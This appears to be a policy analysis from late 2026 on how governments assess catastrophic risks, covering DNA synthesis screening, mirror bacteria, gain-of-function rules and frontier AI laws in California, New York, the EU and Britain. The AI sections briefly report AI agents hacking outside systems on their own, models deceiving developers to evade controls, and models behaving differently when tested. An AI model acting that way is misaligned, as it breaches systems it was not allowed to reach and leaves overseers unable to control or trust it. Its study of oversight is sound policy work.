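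Private companies began screening DNA orders on their own initiative. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace screening to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis, showing that an attacker might not need a natural sample. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the American government published draft recommendations in the Federal Register (2009). Many suppliers now follow a shared protocol, but Gammack, who runs a DNA company, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that nobody can make the others do so. Gammack says screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a competitor that skips it may win the business.

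The first binding American rule on synthetic DNA orders came in 2024. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, explains that researchers with federal life sciences grants could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The order of May 2025 required a replacement for this framework too, and the White House issued one on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The replacement takes full effect in October 2027.

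According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy requires suppliers to be certified before they can sell to federal grantees. They must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and software with mock attacks, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. These may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

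The obligation still depends on who pays for the research. A private laboratory or an individual can buy from a supplier that does no screening. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Neither bill had passed by November, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

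Industry usually resists preventive laws, but its opposition is not the main obstacle to compulsory screening of DNA orders. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such screening, partly because AI may make dangerous organisms easier to design. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that leaders of American DNA companies signed too. Those companies already pay for screening, so a law would mostly add to the costs of competitors that don't screen orders.

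*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American rules with efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain and the EU have moved more slowly, and neither is known to have a binding screening rule in force.

| | Main step so far | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Funding condition of November 2026, in full effect from October 2027 | Federal grantees, and suppliers that want their business |
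| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| European Union | Legislation proposed by the Commission in December 2025 | Nobody until the European Parliament and member states adopt it |

Hopkins thinks the American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will have to screen orders to sell in the United States. This would reduce free-riding only among suppliers that want American customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and proposes putting screening on the agenda for talks between the two governments. China has less reason to resist this than most arms control, since an engineered plague would not stop at its border.

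### Mirror bacteria and the job nobody had

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms use the same form of each. Their proteins, for example, are made of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and it could not evolve from ordinary life.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. Some of them had previously hoped to build mirror cells. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It could therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that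 making one was at least a decade away, but acknowledged large uncertainties.

No public body appears to have had the job of noticing this danger, though several came close to it.

- The select agent rules apply to a list of known pathogens, and a mirror bacterium did not exist to be listed.
- The 2017 framework applied to existing pathogens that somebody proposed to enhance. A harmless bacterium rebuilt in mirror form would not obviously have counted.
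- The government's biosecurity advisory board could have studied the subject, but it mostly answers questions that officials put to it.
- The list of threats required by the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act could have included mirror life, but no such list is public.

GAO had also repeatedly asked for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including private ones, but none existed by December 2025. Such a body might still have missed mirror bacteria, because it would have looked at laboratories that already handle dangerous pathogens, and the early work was ordinary chemistry and cell biology. The National Science Foundation, another federal funder, had supported research towards a mirror cell. Its reviewers were judging the quality of the science and had no particular reason to ask what would happen if the research succeeded.

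Official bodies reacted fairly quickly to the warning. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, though its advice binds no government. Under the American policy of July 2026, "creation of mirror organisms" counts as dangerous gain-of-function research and cannot receive federal funding. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who wants tighter controls, called this excellent. But the provision is a footnote to a funding policy, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories in America or anyone abroad without American funding.

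It is encouraging that scientists noticed the danger about a decade early and that several gave up their own plans. But this depended on a few people choosing to work on a question that did not help their careers. A government cannot count on that happening for the next danger, especially if a company has already invested heavily in the work. A mandate could require a small scientific office to assess each year which lines of research might lead to catastrophe if they succeeded. The office would need to read widely in fields that nobody yet regards as dangerous, and to take evidence from scientists in confidence.

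### What the rules cost useful research

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the 2026 ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research to detect, prevent and treat disease (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but scientists often cannot tell in advance which basic research will lead to one.

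Evidence on the benefits of such research is limited. GAO searched for publications from 2019 to 2024 on its risks and benefits and found eleven relevant ones, seven of which were commentaries. GAO also reviewed official reports and interviewed eight experts. It concluded that the research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. It found broad agreement that the research carried risks, but not on how far it had directly produced vaccines or treatments. These findings support careful review of the most dangerous experiments, but do not show that banning all seven classes would do more good than harm.

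Institutions with federal life sciences funding must now check all their proposed and current life sciences research against the new definitions, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. They must also set up a review committee of at least five experts and train researchers every year. A laboratory studying soil bacteria has to do some of this paperwork even if none of its work could start an epidemic. DNA screening is less of a burden for most scientists because the supplier does it, using software that clears harmless orders.

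### Which experiments count as dangerous

Vague wording makes the burden worse. Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, said the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. A cautious university may well abandon a useful project if it cannot tell whether the project is allowed and could lose five years of funding for guessing wrong.

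A list of pathogens is much clearer than a test based on outcomes, since a researcher either has a listed virus or does not. But a list would have missed mirror bacteria. The 2026 policy defines danger by outcome, so it can cover an organism that nobody has thought of yet, although people will disagree about what an experiment might do. A regulator could use a list for routine cases and an outcome test for the rest, with worked examples of how the test applies and a quick official ruling on request.

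The outcome test can miss unlikely catastrophes, including existential ones. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts think the outcome has a non-trivial likelihood, and the definition excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy gives no numerical threshold. Suppose an experiment had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that killed ten million people. Many scientists would call that highly unlikely, yet the expected loss would be 10,000 deaths. Britain's risk register excludes extreme cases in much the same way. The definition should allow a smaller probability to trigger review when the possible harm is larger.

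### How much an assessment should publish

A good public assessment of biological risk might help an attacker identify the most promising methods and the weakest defences. This problem does not arise for asteroids. In the case of nuclear war, it mostly concerns plans that a few governments already keep secret, whereas much of biology is open science.

The bird flu experiments showed how hard it is to withhold results after the work is done. In 2011 the biosecurity advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of the experiments, but the scientists had already finished them and described them to colleagues. The board changed its mind in spring 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both were published that year. A review before the work begins gives officials more choices, including a safer experiment.

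DNA screening has a similar problem. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants "strategic ambiguity", so that nobody can easily find out which suppliers would let an order through. Suppose that exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would hardly ever fail.

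The new American policy partly conflicts with this goal. Grantees have to know which suppliers are certified, so the list can hardly stay secret, and anyone can then work out which suppliers are not on it. An uncertified supplier may still screen carefully, so the list does not show for certain which suppliers fail to screen. A law that covered every supplier would mostly remove the problem, because an uncertified one could not legally sell.

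Secrecy can also protect officials from criticism. The health department refused to identify the members of its 2017 review group, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed links to gain-of-function research. That is a serious reason to withhold names, but GAO pointed out that the department could still have published the members' qualifications and explained how they applied the criteria. Three years later, GAO found that the department was reporting the number of higher-risk projects and the precautions taken to other federal officials, but not to the public. The 2026 policy requires the new review body to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive information.

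A mandate could settle most of this in advance by requiring two versions of each assessment. The public version would name the responsible official and give the broad classes of danger considered, the number of projects reviewed and refused, and the government's response. The full version, with experimental details and specific weaknesses, would go to a named committee of the legislature and to auditors with security clearance. Somebody outside the agency under review should decide what to withhold, since the agency might otherwise hide its own failures. That decision should be reconsidered after a fixed period.

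Deciding what to publish about a new danger takes more judgement, because the public version may have to contain the warning itself. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published a long technical report along with their article. They could not have persuaded other researchers to stop without explaining why, and an attacker could do little with a technology at least a decade away. If a small group could create the danger next year, the office should first tell the few laboratories, suppliers and regulators able to prevent it, and publish the details only after they had acted, if at all. NIST could similarly publish the share of suppliers that passed its mock attacks and privately give those that failed a deadline to fix the fault.

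## Advanced AI: duties on companies and duties on governments

Most of the binding law on advanced AI applies to the companies that build it. As of December 2026, developers of the most powerful models have to assess catastrophic risks under a California statute and "systemic" risks under the European Union's AI Act. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. No public body, however, appears to have a lasting legal duty to assess the risk that people will lose control of AI. The body that comes closest is a temporary Pentagon committee, which has to consider part of that risk, but only for the American armed forces.

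### What developers must do

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing a stricter bill. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of them has to do the following:

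1. It writes, publishes and follows a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects its models from theft.
2. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and states how far outside evaluators took part.
3. It sends the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
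4. It reports a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The third duty matters because a company may use its strongest models for months before it releases them, if it ever does. Companies choose their own tests and danger thresholds. A company breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

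New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths, twice California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text from the New York State Senate copies most of California's definitions, including its threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

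Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has regulated general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) objects that the Act does not directly confront human extinction. That is true of the Act's text, but a code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025 partly fills the gap. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks in particular, including loss of control. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way to show compliance with the Act.

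| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Harm to assess | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
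| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop an unsafe model | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows the biggest difference. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, though the Act does not oblige it to use these powers. The American fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large.

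The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that no federal statute overrides them yet. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

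### How far fifty deaths is from extinction

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death, injury or damage above the threshold in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

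Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, more than 160 million times the threshold. One advantage of a low threshold is that a developer looking for anything that could kill 51 people should also find the dangers that could kill far more. But the developer does not have to state whether a risk might kill 60 people or most of humanity. An official reading the summaries could therefore struggle to tell the two apart, as could a reader of Britain's risk register, which gives the same score to everything above 1,000 deaths.

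The rest of the definition excludes some routes to an existential catastrophe. A developer could decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is not "material". The single-incident rule leaves out a gradual, irreversible transfer of decisions to AI systems. Both states also exempt lawful federal government activity, which covers most military uses.

The definition of a reportable incident is even narrower, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes two recent cases in which AI agents hacked into outside systems on their own. OpenAI admitted that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models,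 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude had broken into other companies' systems. California's law might not require a report of such a breach if no one was injured and the models did not deceive their developers, even though these near misses are among the best evidence an assessor could have.

### What the state offices must do

SB 53 assigns most of the government's duties to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office must set up a system through which developers and the public can report incidents, and a confidential one through which developers can submit their summaries about internal use. It must review developers' incident reports and, from 1 January 2027, send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed.

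The statute does not require the office to judge the risk summaries, reply to them or combine them into an overall picture. If five developers each told the office that their internal models were becoming harder to supervise, but none had an incident to report, the office could publish an empty yearly report and still comply with the law. The Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the legal definitions still fit the technology. This review helps guard against an outdated threshold but does not assess the danger.

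New York's law goes a little further. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that large developers fund and that can write rules. The office's yearly report, due from 2028, must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law it recommends. The office may also share the summaries about internal use with other government bodies. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers matters such as owners and contact details, so the office cannot refuse it on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

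The federal Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act covers emerging technologies but doesn't mention AI by name, and the next report it requires is not due until 2033.

### The Pentagon's temporary committee

Congress came closest to ordering an official study of human control of AI in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The act required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's tasks include forecasting progress towards artificial general intelligence, studying what rival countries might do with it, and writing a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the full text.

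The committee must also assess how AI could affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". This covers part of the risk of losing control of AI. It would include a targeting system that officers could not switch off, but probably not a commercial model that escaped from its developer. The report is due by 31 January 2027, and its unclassified part will be open to the public. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

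It is unclear how much work the committee has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, though the department did not have to announce it. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before reporting. Basumallik and colleagues note that such committees sometimes achieve little unless a senior member takes a personal interest, and that members of Congress can help by asking about progress. One senator requested a briefing in March.

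The department's record on a related task is poor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon oversees its responsible use of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. A working council on the subject did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department's priorities also favor speed over caution. In a January 2026 memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

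### Testing institutes without a statute

Britain and the United States each have a public institute that tests advanced AI models. Ministers set up the British one, now called the AI Security Institute, inside a government department in 2023. The American one is part of the Commerce Department. No statute appears to let either institute demand a model from a company or block a release, and a later government could close either one without repealing an act.

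The British institute does serious work, but companies decide which models it can test. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a September report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. ITPro reported that by October the institute again had early access to major American models. A company can withdraw access when a test might produce an awkward result. TechTarget describes a US executive order on early government access to advanced models, but that access is also voluntary.

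The American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, therefore spends much less than Britain on testing their models.

*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article in LabourList, proposes that the British institute become the regulator of advanced AI and that Parliament outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence, or smarter-than-human AI. However, engineers may speak less freely to a body that can punish their employer. Parliament could instead give the institute a legal right to examine models and leave enforcement to another body, much as Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation.

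### Promises made in the autumn of 2026

Governments and companies made several voluntary commitments within about two months. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported the first on 29 September, a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed with President Trump. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves.

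The accord now includes deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors will presumably check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Outside audits could still reveal a good deal, and requiring them goes further than SB 53, which only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. But auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them, and a company that misses one of the accord's deadlines breaks no law.

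In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised better protection against AI threats. The government would consider stronger legal protections, prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous systems, and look at how organisations could report incidents and near misses. Narayan said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Polo added that even the reporting rule might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. The criticism seems fair, since Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models and the October pledges did not include them.

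On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; governments and the public learn about risks and incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public good. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

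The third aim could become a binding duty if countries wrote it into law. The proposal does not currently specify which body would have to assess the risk or what would happen if a developer refused. American support is also doubtful, since Trump said in September that AI needed no guardrails except a strong and smart president. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit before acting.

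### What evidence an official assessor would have

An assessor could start from the second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published in February 2026 with the backing of over 30 countries. The report found that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause one, but were improving at relevant tasks such as working for long periods without supervision. Some models could also distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaved well in a test might not behave well in use.

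That report is now ten months old, and more recent official advice is more worrying. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a November letter in which the AI Security Institute said the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. No statute required the institute to give this advice.

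Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody took further measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies took practical and cost-effective ones.

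A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. Without further measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With further measures, it was above 10 per cent for five risks and at least 5 per cent for all 24. The table gives the averages for the risks most relevant to control, weapons and competition.

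| Risk | No further measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Unsafe competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. At $11.8 million a life, a million deaths would cost 118 times the financial threshold, so an expert who expected expensive cyberattacks and another who expected a plague could give the same answer. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030. Readers also cannot simply combine the 24 figures, because the risks overlap. Treating 18 risks as independent, each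 with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one, a reading Saeri and colleagues warn against.

The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some volunteered for the survey, and all the experts rated only risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. Repeated survey rounds can remove misunderstandings, but they cannot establish who is right.

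The survey is better evidence about priorities. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also expected practical measures to reduce every risk, but Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so a legislature cannot use the answers to decide which ones to adopt.

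Other evidence is missing because governments have not collected it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* summarises a British report that treats the loss of meaningful human control as a priority threat and calls the AI "kill switch" a metaphor rather than proven engineering. An official body could test whether operators can reliably shut down a system, and it would not need to estimate the probability of extinction to do so.

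### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. If so, a duty to assess existential risk could make ordinary regulation worse.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect public concern in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then said how worried they were about various outcomes. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. All groups remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

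This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It does not show that the objection is wrong about governments, because a legislative committee has a limited number of days and an agency has a limited number of engineers. Reading a headline also influences people much less than years of campaigning.

Some evidence suggests that policymakers pay more attention to certain dangers, though not clearly to extinction. TechTarget finds that cybersecurity and national security get quick attention, while fairness, jobs and the concentration of power get less, partly because security threats are easier to assign to an existing department. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The state was facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department, so pressure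 from industry and the federal government is a likelier explanation than fear of extinction.

The two kinds of regulation can also use the same tools. Incident reports help officials who study fraud as well as those who study loss of control, and both groups need access to the models. A legislature could reduce the remaining conflict by giving the assessment its own staff and budget, so that it does not take investigators away from discrimination cases.

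### Whether regulators know enough and can move fast enough

Another common objection is that officials understand AI less well than the companies do and work too slowly to regulate it. The Pentagon's timetable supports this. Under another section of the 2026 defence act, a standard method for assessing the department's AI models is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that companies release new frontier models many times a year. A company that released one every two months would release nine in the 18 months before the method was due, and 60 in the ten years between reports under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

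Laws can quickly become outdated. For example, a law that covers only models trained with more than a set number of computing operations may miss a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposed a federal bill that would block state AI rules for three years, made a similar point: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

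Governments can correct their lack of knowledge more easily than their lack of speed. The British institute shows that a government can hire people able to test the best models if it pays for them, while the Pentagon did not pay and has been left with empty posts. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than a lack of skilled staff, because only the companies know what their unreleased models can do. SB 53 addresses this with its quarterly summaries, though California has not told anyone to analyse them.

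Speed is a serious problem for a regulator that has to approve each model, because a slow or badly informed decision could hold back a useful system or give official approval to a dangerous one. Speed matters much less for a duty to assess, since a permanent body would not need to finish a new study for every release. It could track a few measures over time, such as how long models work without supervision, how often monitors catch deception in tests, how much AI systems contribute to their own development, and whether operators can shut them down. The law could require an update every three months, and an immediate one when a measure passed a set level, similar to NASA's threshold for asteroid warnings. Choosing those levels would be harder than it is for asteroids because nobody knows how much autonomy is too much.

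### Does international law already require governments to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that existing international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Human rights law also requires states to protect life, which can mean acting against threats from private companies. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI development because experts cannot rule out that AI will cause extinction.

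The second step is stronger than the first, because it is well established that a state's duty to protect life includes some duty to prevent foreseeable threats from others. The status of the precautionary principle is much less certain. Druzin and colleagues, who accept that lawyers still disagree about its exact content, apply it to a danger whose likelihood scientists dispute. A government could reply that the risk is too speculative to count as foreseeable, or that slowing AI would cause deaths by delaying new medicines.

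If a court accepted the argument, every state that recognised the obligation would have to act, which could reduce free-riding in a way that no national statute can. But the obligation would not specify a responsible agency, a deadline or an acceptable level of risk. It would be even vaguer than the Welsh duty to future generations, which the High Court declined to enforce. Governments would also have to agree to obey the ruling. The argument may be most useful to legislators, who could cite it when proposing a statute that supplies the missing details.
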